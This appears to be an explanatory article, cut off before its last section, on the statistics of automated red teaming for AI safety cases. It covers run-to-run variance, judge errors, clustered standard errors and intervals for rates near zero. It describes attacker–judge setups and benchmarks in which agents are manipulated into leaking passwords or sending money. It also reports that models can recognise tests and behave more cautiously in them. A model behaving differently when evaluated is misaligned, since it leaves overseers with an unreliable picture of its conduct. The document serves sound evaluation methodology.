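# How much weight high-variance red-team results can carry in an AI safety case

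## Safety cases and automated red teaming

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal use to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and carmakers, hospitals and others have since adopted the practice. Developers of the most capable AI systems have begun to use safety cases too. Part of their evidence comes from automated red teaming, in which software, usually another AI model, searches for inputs that make a system misbehave. Because the search depends partly on chance, repeating it on the same system can give a different result, sometimes a very different one, which makes it hard to say how much of a safety argument should rest on it.

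### Claims, argument and evidence

Most writers on AI use a definition of a safety case that goes back to the UK Ministry of Defence. It requires a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" argument that a system is safe for a particular application in a particular environment. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, quotes this definition in its plans for safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives (what would count as safe enough), arguments, evidence and scope (the conditions under which the argument holds). It also adopts a presumption from other industries that a system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe, so a gap in the evidence counts against the developer.

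Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* is a notation for laying out safety cases. A claim is a statement that a reader can assess as true or false, and evidence, such as a test report, supports it. The argument explains why the evidence, if sound, makes the claim true, and is the part people most easily leave out. Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, criticise a published AI safety case in which a claim about cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two.

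Suppose a developer wants to release an AI assistant to the public. Without safeguards, the model could give real help to someone planning serious harm, so the developer trains it to refuse such requests and filters its inputs and outputs. The safety case's top-level claim is that these safeguards stop a persistent novice from getting dangerous help.

This is a reduced version of the case that Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) work out in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, and their definitions make the claim less vague. A novice has little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend. A misuse attempt means more than two weeks of effort. The developer's argument runs roughly as follows: red-team attackers could not get dangerous help, or needed so much effort that a novice would give up, and the test was a fair stand-in for the novice. The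 second half of that sentence needs support of its own:

1. The requests in the test resemble what a novice would ask for.
2. The safeguards in the test are no stronger than those the public will meet.
3. The attackers in the test are at least as capable, as well resourced and as determined as a novice.
4. The model behaves in the test as it will behave in use.

Clymer and colleagues support the third claim with evidence suited to human attackers. The developer hires contractors with a record of evading safeguards, pays them large sums for succeeding, and makes sure they hold no equity in the company. Hardly any of this evidence applies to an attacking model, so a developer that replaces the contractors with one must show in some other way that the model searches for ways around the safeguards at least as well as a novice who has weeks to spend and can look for ready-made methods online.

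Feakins and colleagues raise a more basic objection to relying on tests at all. They say that in AI safety cases, developers tend to argue that a system is safe because they could not find problems with it. They point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and that test flights are only one step. The objection is fair, but AISI notes that the AI field lacks the established theory that older industries draw on. AI safety cases will therefore probably rely on tests more than an aircraft engineer would like.

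### What happens in a run

An automated red-team exercise has a target (the system under test), an attacker that writes inputs for it, and a judge that decides whether a response counts as a failure. The attacker and the judge are often language models themselves. The developer supplies the goals, such as a list of dangerous requests the safeguards should block. The developer also sets a budget (in attempts, conversation turns or money) and a stopping rule, such as moving to the next goal after one success or fifty attempts.

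Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, has this layout, although it looks more for worrying behaviour in general than for ways around safeguards. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and has since handed its development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs. In the current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the attacker (there called the auditor) reads a short scenario text, invents a user and a setting, and talks to the target for up to 30 turns by default. If the target resists, the auditor can roll back the conversation and try another approach. A judge model then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on each of up to 38 built-in dimensions and justifies each score in writing. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditor models each ran 181 scenarios once, producing 362 transcripts per target, and three judges scored every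 transcript.

Petri's users call the scenario texts "seeds", but in programming a seed is usually the number that starts a program's random choices. The second meaning is the one that matters for questions of chance, because a new random seed makes the search take a different path even if the goals, models and budget stay the same.

A run is one complete execution of the exercise with a fixed budget and configuration. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, warns against treating each attempt within a run as a separate test. An attacker that makes a hundred attempts, adjusting each one based on the previous response, has carried out one trial. To repeat the trial, the developer has to start again with a new seed and nothing carried over from the first run.

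At the end the developer has transcripts, the judge's verdicts on them and, usually, an attack success rate. This rate is the share of either attempts or goals for which the judge decides that an attack succeeded, and the two shares can differ widely. Suppose the developer in the example sets 200 goals and allows up to 50 attempts at each, stopping at the first success. If the attacker succeeds on four goals, using 100 attempts on those four in total, the attack success rate is 2% of goals but only about 0.04% of attempts (4 in 9,900).

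Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published attack success rates mostly count the goals an attack achieves at least once. Anyone can raise such a rate by trying more often. An attack that works on 1% of attempts has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent attempts (1 − 0.99³⁹²). The number 392 comes from a real comparison of two attack methods, in which one scored 89% using the best of 392 responses per goal and the other scored 31% using a single response per goal.

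### Existence, rate and absence

People cite red-team results to support three different claims. The first is that a failure exists, meaning that some input gets dangerous help out of the system. The second is that failures occur at a certain rate, such as on fewer than 1% of dangerous requests. The third is that serious failures are absent, or at least so hard to find that a novice would give up first. The developer in the example needs the third claim, but red teaming is much better at showing that failures exist.

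A single verified failure shows that the system can fail, no matter how many earlier runs found nothing or how lucky the seed was. Someone does have to check that the failure is real, because judges make mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues mention one judge that flagged responses containing only an end-of-text marker. How much a real failure damages the safety case depends partly on who could exploit it. In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the red team gets deliberate advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or looser filter thresholds, to make up for the greater effort a real attacker might invest. A vulnerability found this way is real, but a novice may still be unable to exploit it.

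A clean result, meaning a run or campaign that finds no failure, establishes much less. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Structured programming*, a working paper of August 1969, that testing can reveal that a program has bugs but can never show that it has none. There are far too many possible inputs for any sample to cover. Dijkstra's remedy was to prove programs correct from their text. AI developers cannot simply do the same, because AISI wrote in 2024 that most of them did not use formal proofs of safety and that it was unclear whether the approach could scale to their models. They have to search for failures instead, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists missed vulnerabilities as a known weakness of red teams. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that finding no risks does not imply that the risks are low.

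The value of a clean result depends on how likely the search was to find a hole if there was one. If the safeguards have one serious hole, the detection probability is the chance that a single run finds it. At a detection probability of 90%, a clean result would be surprising if the hole existed, so the developer learns a good deal from one. At 10%, nine runs in ten would come back clean despite the hole. AISI classes a red team's failure to break the safeguards as negative evidence, and holds that trusting it requires positive arguments that the search was reliable, for example that the team was capable and had good incentives. In the example, the third supporting claim covers the attacker's reliability, so the clean result can be no stronger than the support for that claim.

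Clean results can still be evidence about failure rates, since Dijkstra's remark concerns only complete absence. Kaur shows that this evidence can be strong when the failures are fairly common. On a fixed test of 520 independent prompts, a system that fails 1% of the time has about a 0.5% chance of a clean result, and a system that fails half as often has about a 7% chance. A clean result is therefore about fourteen times as likely at the lower rate. With failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the chances are 59% and 77%, so a clean result does little to distinguish the two rates. Catastrophic failures may well be rare, although Kaur notes that their true rates are contested and largely unmeasured.

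### Variance and bias

Variance and bias both make these results harder to interpret. Variance is the difference in results between runs on an unchanged system. In *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026), for instance, an automated tool produced between 0 and 16 findings across five random seeds. Bias is an error that all runs make in the same direction. Repeating runs helps with variance, because lucky and unlucky runs tend to average out, but it doesn't reduce bias.

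The judge is one source of bias, and Chouldechova and colleagues give a simple formula for its effect. Let *a* be the true success rate per attempt, *t* the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and *f* the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is then, on average, *ta* + *f*(1 − *a*). If the true rate is 1% and the judge catches 90% of real successes but wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses, the measured rate will average about 2.9%. Further runs reduce the uncertainty around that figure but don't correct the bias.

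That bias makes the system look worse than it is, which wastes effort but seldom endangers anyone. Other biases make it look safer than it is. Anthropic reports in *Petri 2.0* that many capable models can recognise a test, and may behave more cautiously in one than they would in real use. More realistic scenarios, together with a filter on the auditor's behaviour, cut the rate of this awareness in Claude models by a median of 47%. About half of the measured awareness therefore remains, and the measure mainly counts awareness that the models put into words. A model that recognised the test without saying so would undermine the fourth supporting claim in the example, and the score would not show it.

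The attacker can have blind spots as well, and these may matter most when red teaming finds no hole in the safeguards. If each run independently has a 30% chance of finding a hole that exists, ten runs would all miss it only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰), so ten clean runs are good evidence that the hole isn't there. But if the attacking model never tries the one approach that works, its chance is zero in every run, and ten clean runs are no better evidence than one. The developer cannot tell from the results alone which case applies. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends keeping the red team separate from the people who build the safeguards, to make shared blind spots less likely. This lowers the risk but does not show how much remains.

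The developer in the example may therefore have only one run, or a handful, whose results could easily have been different, and wants to use them to support a claim about what a stranger with weeks to spend would fail to find. How much weight the results can carry depends partly on how many runs there are and how much their results vary, and partly on errors that the runs share, which more runs will not expose.

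## Why repeated red-team runs give different results

If the developer in the example repeated its exercise with the same models, 200 goals and budget, it would probably get a different number. Chance affects the result through the path the attacker's search takes, the target's sampling, the choice of goals and scenarios, the judge's errors, and limits on time or money. Some published exercises give nearly the same result when repeated, while others vary widely.

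### The attacker's path and the target's sampling

An attacker repeatedly chooses what to try next and which earlier attempt to build on. The program makes some of these choices with random numbers, which the seed determines, and the attacking model makes others as it writes. If each attempt were independent of the earlier ones, good and bad luck would largely cancel out over several hundred attempts. But an adaptive attacker does more of what has already worked, so luck at the start of a run affects the result much more than luck at the end.

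For example, suppose a system has a single hole, each fresh attempt has a 2% chance of finding it, and half of the attacker's variations on a successful attempt also succeed. An attacker that finds the hole on attempt 10 of 100 uses the remaining 90 on variations and ends with about 46 successes, while one that finds it on attempt 90 ends with about 6. In roughly 13% of runs (0.98¹⁰⁰), the attacker never finds the hole and has no successes. The number of successes therefore depends mostly on how early the attacker finds the hole, even though the system is the same in every run.

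*Large Empirical Case Study* uses Go-Explore, an algorithm that is adaptive in this sense, to look for failures in an AI agent that can use email, files and other tools. Go-Explore keeps an archive of the distinct situations it has reached. At each step it picks one of them, favouring those it has visited least, returns to it, tries small changes to the actions that led there, and adds any new situation to the archive. What a run finds late therefore depends on what entered the archive early. Refusals make this dependence worse because they look alike, so a run that meets mostly refusals at the start has few distinct situations to build on. Under a simple way of telling situations apart, 96% of the attacker's different requests ended up as the same archive entry.

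The target model's responses also vary by chance. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely word. The same attack can therefore fail once and work the next time, and in an adaptive search, a single unlucky refusal may change which attacks the rest of the run tries. This is one reason fixing the seed doesn't make a run repeatable. In *Large Empirical Case Study*, the target had a temperature of 0.7, and three 60-second runs from the same seed produced 7, 0 and 0 findings.

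A developer could set the temperature to zero, so that the target always picks the most likely word. That removes most of the target's randomness, but *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026) cites a warning in Anthropic's documentation that results can still vary. It also changes what the developer is testing. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux et al., 2025) cites evidence that models which look robust at zero temperature can still produce harmful content a significant share of the time under ordinary sampling. In the safety case, the developer claims that the model behaves in the test as it will in use, so the test should run at the settings the public will get, even though the results will vary more.

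### Goals and scenarios

Red-team runs can give different results because they test different goals, as happens when an auditor model invents new scenarios for each run or a second team writes its own list. A developer who reuses a fixed list of goals removes this source of variation.

A fixed list of goals can make red-team results look more reliable than they are. Let *pᵢ* be the chance that the attacker achieves goal *i* in any one run. If the outcomes for different goals are independent, the variance of the number of successes from run to run is the sum of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) over all the goals. Goals that the attacker always or never achieves add nothing to this sum. If the attacker always achieved 100 of the developer's 200 goals and never achieved the other 100, every run would score exactly 50%, but the developer would still know little about how the attacker would do on a different 200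 goals.

Red-team results can vary widely with the tasks used. In *SEA*, a November 2026 benchmark, He, Han and colleagues (2026) had an attacking model try to manipulate AI agents into sending money or giving up passwords. The attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4 on 18.1% of the Chinese tasks and 43.1% of the English ones, but against Gemini 3.1 on 52.5% of the Chinese tasks and 38.8% of the English ones. The researchers designed the two sets separately to suit each culture, so these gaps reflect differences in content as well as language. Who wrote the tasks mattered even more. Against one small model, attacks using human-written tasks succeeded 84.3% of the time, compared with 31.3% for the best AI-written set. Each human-written task took about an hour to design. A developer that has a model write the tasks may get a consistently low success rate and learn little about what a determined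 person would achieve.

Small technical choices can also change the result when a second team tries to reproduce it. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on one model several times, changing only details such as the formatting template around the prompt and the model's numerical precision. All the versions were reasonable attempts at the same experiment. Among those that kept the standard system instructions, the attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%.

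### The judge

An AI judge samples its verdicts, so it may give different grades if it grades the same response twice. Different judges may also have different biases, and most published figures on judge instability are about these differences between judges. A developer that uses the same judge throughout won't see such differences between its own runs, but it will if it changes judges or compares its results with those of someone who used a different judge.

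Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, measured how often two judges disagree about the same responses. They ran Garak, a widely used open-source tool that sends large sets of attacks to a model and grades the responses, and collected about 23,000 responses from three models at zero temperature. They graded each response with both Garak's default judge, which mostly looks for keywords and patterns, and an AI model. Across 25 attack categories, the share of responses on which the judges disagreed ranged from 1.3% to 97%. It was above 5% in 22 categories and above half in six.

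To find out which judge was right, Erez and colleagues used a third model as a referee. In the 22 unstable categories, the default judge agreed with the referee on 72% of responses and the AI judge on 89%, though the default judge did better in four categories. A majority vote among three AI judges scored 88%, slightly below the best of the three alone. The referee also made mistakes. It agreed with a human annotator on 93% of 200 responses, and 10 of its 14 errors were failed attacks that it counted as successes.

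Erez and colleagues conclude that a reported success rate can be off by up to 33 percentage points in either direction. That margin is the share of responses on which the AI judge and the referee disagree. It is closer to a worst case than to a typical error, because the rate would be that far off only if all the mistakes were in the same direction, and in practice some of them cancel out.

Judges seem to agree much better when someone has defined in advance exactly what a failure would look like. *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) has 155 ready-made cases in which planted material is meant to steer an AI agent into unsafe behaviour, and each case has its own rule for deciding whether the attempt succeeded. For three combinations of agent and model, an AI judge that didn't know the rules' verdicts agreed with them on 93 to 94% of cases. The total numbers of successes were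 even closer, at 24 against 26, 69 against 66, and 53 against 55.

Swapping judges can also distort comparisons between models. Beyer and colleagues had two common judges grade 5.27 million responses and found that the success rates differed between judges by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular models, even though all four models in that comparison descended from the same one. A developer could face this problem after updating its safeguards, because the update might change the style of the model's refusals and the judge might react to the style.

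Wrong verdicts distort the results more when the attacker gets many tries. Suppose the developer's judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses, and the attacker has up to 50 attempts at each goal. If the mistakes were independent, a perfectly safe system would appear to fail on about 64% of the goals (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). The real figure would probably be lower, because the judge will tend to make similar mistakes on similar responses to the same goal. Beyer and colleagues recommend that anyone running such a search check the apparent successes by hand.

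An adaptive attacker can also favour attempts that the judge wrongly scores as successful. In one experiment in *Large Empirical Case Study*, the tool earned extra points for behaviour that looked like a successful attack, and all 18 of its findings were false alarms.

### Time and service limits

Some budgets limit time or money instead of the number of attempts. *Large Empirical Case Study* gave most of its runs between 20 and 180 seconds, so slow replies from the model's provider would have meant fewer attempts. Runs of 20, 60 and 150 seconds produced 0, 0 and 1 findings, but there was only one run at each length, all from the same seed. The tool's results vary too much for three runs to show whether more time helps.

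Problems at the model provider can affect results more than anything the attacker does. Erdem had four older models each make 100 attacks on an unchanged target with three known flaws. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the attacker, errors from Anthropic's overloaded servers cut short 39 runs. The other 61 all exploited all three flaws, so whether a Claude run fully succeeded depended on server load.

In an earlier draft, Erdem mistook these errors for safety refusals and reported a refusal rate of 42%, which an audit of the full logs later corrected. A developer could make a similar mistake with worse consequences. If the attacker loses its connection and the log records only that no attack succeeded, the run looks exactly like one in which the system resisted every attack.

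### From no findings to sixteen

The count that went from none to sixteen comes from the central experiment in *Large Empirical Case Study* (January 2026). The experiment tested the July 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini with two configurations of the red-teaming tool, which differ in how they decide whether two situations are the same. "Tools-only" compares the names of the tools the agent has used. "Full-intent" also compares the messages and the tools' inputs and outputs. Each configuration ran for 90 seconds from each of five seeds.

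| Seed | Findings, tools-only | Findings, full-intent |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 2 | 16 |
| 123 | 0 | 0 |
| 456 | 1 | 1 |
| 789 | 3 | 4 |
| 1337 | 3 | 2 |
| Mean | 1.8 | 4.6 |
| Standard deviation, as printed | 1.3 | 6.0 |

Full-intent produced about two and a half times as many findings, but the whole difference comes from seed 42. On the other four seeds, each configuration produced seven findings.

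The paper calls this an eightfold spread, and in one place describes it as the gap between seed 42 and the five-seed average. This is a mistake, because seed 42's result of 16 is only about 3.5 times the average of 4.6. The factor of eight instead compares the two configurations on seed 42, whose results were 16 and 2.

Counts of uncommon events vary a good deal even when nothing unusual is going on. If findings turned up independently and at a constant average rate, the counts would follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. Dividing the variance by the mean therefore gives a simple test. A ratio near 1 is ordinary counting noise, and a much larger ratio means that findings come in clumps, or that some runs are more productive than others for reasons beyond counting noise. For tools-only the ratio is 1.3²/1.8, or about 0.9. For full-intent it is 6.0²/4.6, or about 7.8.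 (The five counts actually have a standard deviation of 6.5, which would make the ratio 9.3.)

With only five runs, counting noise alone would put the ratio between about 0.1 and 2.8 in 95% of cases. The tools-only ratio is well inside that range, though its findings could still clump. The full-intent ratio is far outside it. If the 23 full-intent findings had landed on the five seeds at random, some seed would have received 16 or more only about twice in a million tries.

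Early luck would produce this pattern. If each run has its own rate of findings, λ, which depends on how its first attempts went, the expected ratio is 1 + Var(λ)/E(λ). If one run in five starts well and then makes 16 findings on average, while the others average 1.75, the ratio is about 8. These numbers come from the experiment, so their fit doesn't confirm the explanation, but they show that one good start in five is enough to produce a ratio this high.

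All the evidence of extra scatter comes from that one run. Without it, the full-intent ratio falls to 1.7, which counting noise could easily produce. A developer who had used only the other four seeds would have thought the tool fairly steady. The same run undermines the paper's tentative observation that averages settle after three or four seeds. In the order the paper uses, with the 16 first, the running average goes 16, 8, 5.7, 5.3, 4.6. In the reverse order, it would have gone 2, 3, 2.3, 1.8 and then jumped to 4.6. The paper acknowledges trying only one order and advises others to check how many seeds their own set-up needs.

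The study's most dramatic result, the 16 findings, may also consist entirely of false alarms. A finding in this study is an alert from an automatic detector, and 70 to 90% of findings across the experiments were false alarms. The paper counts a finding as a verified attack only if malicious input led directly to a dangerous action and the action succeeded. It doesn't report the number of verified attacks for the five-seed comparison. But in another experiment, a run with the full-intent scheme, the same seed and the same 90 seconds also produced 16 findings, and none was a verified attack.

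For a safety case, how many times a run finds a failure matters less than whether it finds one at all, and the two configurations were much more alike in that respect. Both raised at least one alert on four of the five seeds and none on seed 123, where, according to the paper, the search never got going. The variation in the counts therefore exaggerates the uncertainty that matters most to the developer. It would be more useful to know how often a run makes at least one verified finding, but we can't estimate that from unverified alerts on five seeds.

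*Large Empirical Case Study* also ran many agents for 60 seconds each, all with different seeds. Together, about 20 agents found four types of attack. With 100 agents, the number of attacks rose to 54, but they were all of the same four types. The target may have had only four kinds of weakness, or the tool may be unable to find the others.

Because the target model is old, these numbers are only a limited guide to current systems. The paper mentions in passing that a model with less safety training yielded between 132 and 144 attacks, a much narrower spread in relative terms. This fits the general pattern that counts vary more, relative to their average, when the average is small. A developer with good safeguards should therefore expect relatively noisy red-team results.

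### Steadier results

Other exercises have varied far less between runs. In *AMT-X*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) ran an automated attacker three times on the same 42 combinations of target model and goal. It obtained complete and usable harmful answers on 28, 29 and 33 of them (66.7%, 69.0% and 78.6%). Sampling error alone is enough to explain this 12-point range, though three runs are too few to rule out a small extra effect. If every attack had the same 71.4% chance of success, independently of the others, the standard deviation between runs would be about 7.0 points (the square root of 0.714 × 0.286 / 42). The observed standard deviation is 6.3 points.

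This attacker is adaptive too, so adaptation by itself doesn't make results erratic. Its results probably vary less because each of the 42 attacks can succeed only once. A lucky start can turn a failed attack into a success, but it can't produce sixteen findings. The definition of success affected the score more than chance did. Under a looser criterion, which a partly usable answer could meet, the same three runs scored between 97.6% and 100%.

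Jin and colleagues repeated 60 of their 155 cases and got 25, 25 and 29 successes, an average of 43.9% with a standard deviation of 3.8 points. If the attacks had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the standard deviation would have been about 6.4 points. The formula for a fixed list of goals predicts a smaller spread, because some cases nearly always succeed and others nearly never do. The attacks in this benchmark are also ready-made, so there is no search to amplify early luck. The subtotals varied more than the total, with the count rising from 2 out of 10 to 6 out of 10 in one area of risk and falling from 4 to 1 in another. Jin and colleagues note that 16 of their 30 finer categories had the same count in all three runs, but each category contained only two cases, so the counts had little room to differ.

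He and colleagues repeated six small parts of their benchmark three times each. The standard deviation of the success rate ranged from 0 to 11.5 points and averaged 7.1. The reported figures are consistent with each part containing six to ten tasks, so one task would change the success rate by 10 to 17 points, and even the largest deviation amounts to about one task. The variation between repeated runs was small compared with the 25-point gap between GPT-5.4's Chinese and English results.

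Three repeats are too few to estimate how often a run fails completely. Erdem's 100 runs per model are enough, and because the target's three flaws were known, they also show whether a run that exploits one flaw is more likely to exploit the others. If exploiting each flaw were independent of exploiting the others, the share of runs that exploit all three would be the product of the three individual rates. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite exploited the flaws in 92%, 92% and 85% of its runs, so independence would predict that 72% of its runs exploit all three.

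| Attacking model | Runs exploiting all three flaws | Expected if separate | Runs exploiting none | Expected if separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 27 | 31 | 4.5 |
| qwen2.5-coder 14B | 25 | 15 | 21 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 72 | 8 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 56 | 0 | 0.1 |

GPT-4o-mini's results match the assumption of independent trials almost exactly, even though it went through the stages of the attack in 98 different sequences over 100 runs. For the other three models, both extremes are more common than that assumption predicts. Claude's excess comes from the overloaded servers, and qwen often declared the job finished too early. Claude also ran at a temperature of 1.0 and the rest at 0.3, so the table is a poor guide to which attacker is the most consistent.

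Gemini's row is the most instructive for a developer hoping for a clean result, because eight of its 100 runs missed all three flaws. Its rates for the individual flaws would predict about one such run in a thousand if the misses were independent. In those eight runs, Gemini stopped while it was still surveying the target, whereas in each of the other 92 it exploited at least two flaws. A developer who checked only the outcomes would count the eight as clean results, but could see from the logs that the searches had barely begun. A developer can guard against this mistake by deciding before the campaign how much of a search a run must complete to count, and by repeating any run that falls short.

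## Estimating an attack success rate from repeated runs

Once the developer has repeated any runs that stopped too early, it has one set of results per run. It wants to estimate a single success rate from them, with an interval showing how far off that estimate might be. The usual mistakes make the interval too narrow, so the developer claims more certainty in the safety case than the runs support.

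### Runs as the unit of evidence

Attempts within a run have correlated outcomes, so a hundred of them give the developer less information than a hundred independent attempts would. Gros and Gleave (2026) show how much less in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*. They compared ways of laying out the prompt for an AI judge, using an automated attacker to search for text that would win an undeserved verdict. For each combination of model, task and layout, they ran 18 searches, using six seeds for each of three attacking models. They then tested the best attack from each search on 60 new items. New items matter because an attack chosen for doing well on one set usually does somewhat worse on another.

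When GPT-5.4 graded maths answers under the plainest layout, the attacks succeeded on 28% of items on average. The standard deviation between searches was 36 percentage points, because some searches found a very successful attack and others found almost nothing. If all 1,080 verdicts (18 searches × 60 items) were independent, the standard error would be 1.4 points and the 95% interval would run from 25% to 31%. Treating each search as one observation gives a standard error of 36/√18, or 8.5 points, and an interval from 10% to 46%.

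If runs differ in length, the developer can use a clustered standard error. Let *yᵣᵢ* be 1 if attempt *i* in run *r* succeeds and 0 if it fails, *ȳ* the overall success rate per attempt, and *N* the total number of attempts. Then

SE = (1/*N*) × √( Σᵣ [ Σᵢ (*yᵣᵢ* − *ȳ*) ]² )

The inner sum adds the deviations within a run before squaring them, so a run in which every attack succeeds counts as one large deviation instead of many small ones. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives an equivalent formula. With many runs of equal length, the result nearly equals the standard deviation of the run averages divided by the square root of the number of runs.

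Clustering multiplies the variance by a factor that survey statisticians call the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. Here *m* is the number of attempts per run, and *ρ* measures how alike attempts from the same run are, from 0 (no more alike than attempts from different runs) to 1 (identical). In the GPT-5.4 example, the design effect is about 39 and *ρ* is about 0.64, so the 1,080 verdicts give about as precise an estimate as 28 independent ones would. Testing each attack on 600 items instead of 60 would barely reduce the standard error, while doubling the number of runs would cut it by 29%.

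Goals can also form clusters, for example if the developer's 200 goals are 20 requests in ten wordings each. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of such clusters on school maths problems, many of which are variants of a shared template. A model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when there were ten variants of each of ten templates. Nominal 95% intervals that ignored the templates were about 13 to 14 points wide in both cases, but they contained the true score 99% of the time in the first case and 51% in the second.

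### Five runs, and how many more

In the five-seed experiment described earlier, the full-intent configuration averaged 4.6 findings per run, with a reported standard deviation of 6.0. Five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so the 95% interval uses a multiplier of 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96. The interval is 4.6 ± 2.78 × 6.0/√5, or about −2.9 to 12.1.

The lower end of the interval is negative, which is impossible for a count of findings. The method assumes that the averages of repeated five-run experiments would follow a roughly symmetrical bell curve, which is a poor assumption when one run has 16 findings and the others have between 0 and 4. The upper end of the interval is therefore doubtful too. Still, the calculation is enough to show that the five runs give only a very imprecise estimate of the mean.

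To estimate the mean to within *h*, the developer needs about (1.96*s*/*h*)² runs, where *s* is the standard deviation between runs. Getting within half of the mean (*h* = 2.3) takes about 26 runs, and getting within a tenth takes about 650. These figures depend on the pilot runs used to estimate *s*. The five counts actually have a standard deviation of 6.5, which raises the number of runs needed to get within half of the mean to 31. Leaving out the seed that produced 16 findings lowers both the mean and the standard deviation, and getting within half of the new mean takes 15 runs.

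Because the first estimate is very uncertain, it makes sense to update it as results come in. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends adding samples until the interval narrows to a width the evaluator chose in advance. Stopping based on the width is much safer than stopping based on the result, because a developer that stops as soon as the success rate looks low enough will tend to stop after a chance run of failed attacks.

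Bootstrapping is a popular way to avoid the bell-curve assumption. A program draws five results at random from the five observed, allowing repeats, and takes their average. It does this thousands of times and reports the middle 95% of the averages. For the full-intent counts, this gives an interval of 0.8 to 10.4. The interval no longer includes impossible values, but it is also narrower than the bell-curve interval. The narrowing is unjustified because about a third of the redrawn samples leave out the run with 16 findings, and none can contain a run with more than 16.

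Qiu found that resampling whole groups can work badly when there are few of them. Coverage was 85% with ten templates. On a benchmark of software tasks, it was 53% with two code repositories and 0% with one, since resampling a single repository always returns the same data. Estimating *ρ* from other data and widening the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect gave 93% to 98% coverage for single-attempt scores. A developer could estimate *ρ* from its earlier campaigns, provided the new safeguards haven't changed how strongly results cluster.

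### Rates near zero

The usual 95% confidence interval for a success rate *p̂* from *N* independent trials is *p̂* ± 1.96√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*N*). It shrinks as the observed rate approaches zero and has no width at zero. If the true rate is 1%, there is a 37% chance that 100 independent attempts all fail, and the formula then gives an interval of exactly 0% to 0%. A different bound is needed when no attempts succeed, but the formula is also unreliable when only a few do.

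Bowyer and colleagues tested this method on simulated evaluations with known true rates. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. The simulated rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a developer whose safeguards nearly always hold should expect worse coverage than this average.

Three alternatives work better. Wilson's method tests each possible true rate and keeps it if the observed result would be unsurprising, using the spread expected at that rate rather than at the observed one. The exact method, Clopper–Pearson, does the same with binomial probabilities. It guarantees at least 95% coverage, which tends to make its intervals too wide. A simple Bayesian method starts by treating all rates as equally likely. After *S* successes in *N* trials, it gives a Beta(1 + *S*, 1 + *N* − *S*) distribution,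 and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution.

| Method | 4 of 5 runs raise an alert | 4 of 200 goals achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (normal) | 45% to 115% | 0.1% to 3.9% |
| Wilson | 38% to 96% | 0.8% to 5.0% |
| Exact | 28% to 99% | 0.5% to 5.0% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely | 36% to 96% | 0.8% to 5.0% |

The first column of results comes from the seed experiment, and the second from the developer's invented run. In the second column, the ordinary method gives an upper limit that is too low, 3.9% compared with 5.0% for the other three. Even 5.0% may be too low, because all four methods treat the goals as independent and a single run can't show how much results vary between runs.

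A hierarchical Bayesian model can account for both kinds of variation. In the version Bowyer and colleagues use, each cluster (here, each run) has its own success rate, drawn from a Beta(*dθ*, *d*(1 − *θ*)) distribution, where *θ* is the overall rate and a larger *d* means the runs are more alike. If the results suggest that *d* is large, the model treats attempts as nearly independent. If *d* is small, the number of runs matters most and the interval widens. The developer can add levels for attackers or goals. AISI's HiBayES software fits models of this general kind.

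In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations with clustered questions, only the hierarchical model had the right coverage at every sample size, but it had an advantage because they had generated the data from the same model. When the data didn't match their starting assumptions, the Bayesian intervals generally did at least as well as the ordinary ones. With only five runs, though, the starting assumption about *d* strongly affects the interval, so it would be wise to report the interval under more than one assumption.

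None of these intervals accounts for the judge's mistakes. If the developer knows how often the judge catches real successes (*t*) and how often it flags harmless responses (*f*), it can reverse the earlier formula and estimate the true rate as (measured rate − *f*)/(*t* − *f*). In the earlier example, with a measured rate of 2.9% and *f* at 2%, this recovers the true rate of about 1%. But if *f* is really 1%, the estimate rises to about 2.1%, and if *f* is 2.9%, it falls to zero. Someone would have to check about 750 harmless responses by hand to know *f* to within one percentage point. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents software that corrects intervals for judge error, and describes calculating statistics directly from raw judge scores as the status quo.

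### Success within *k* attempts

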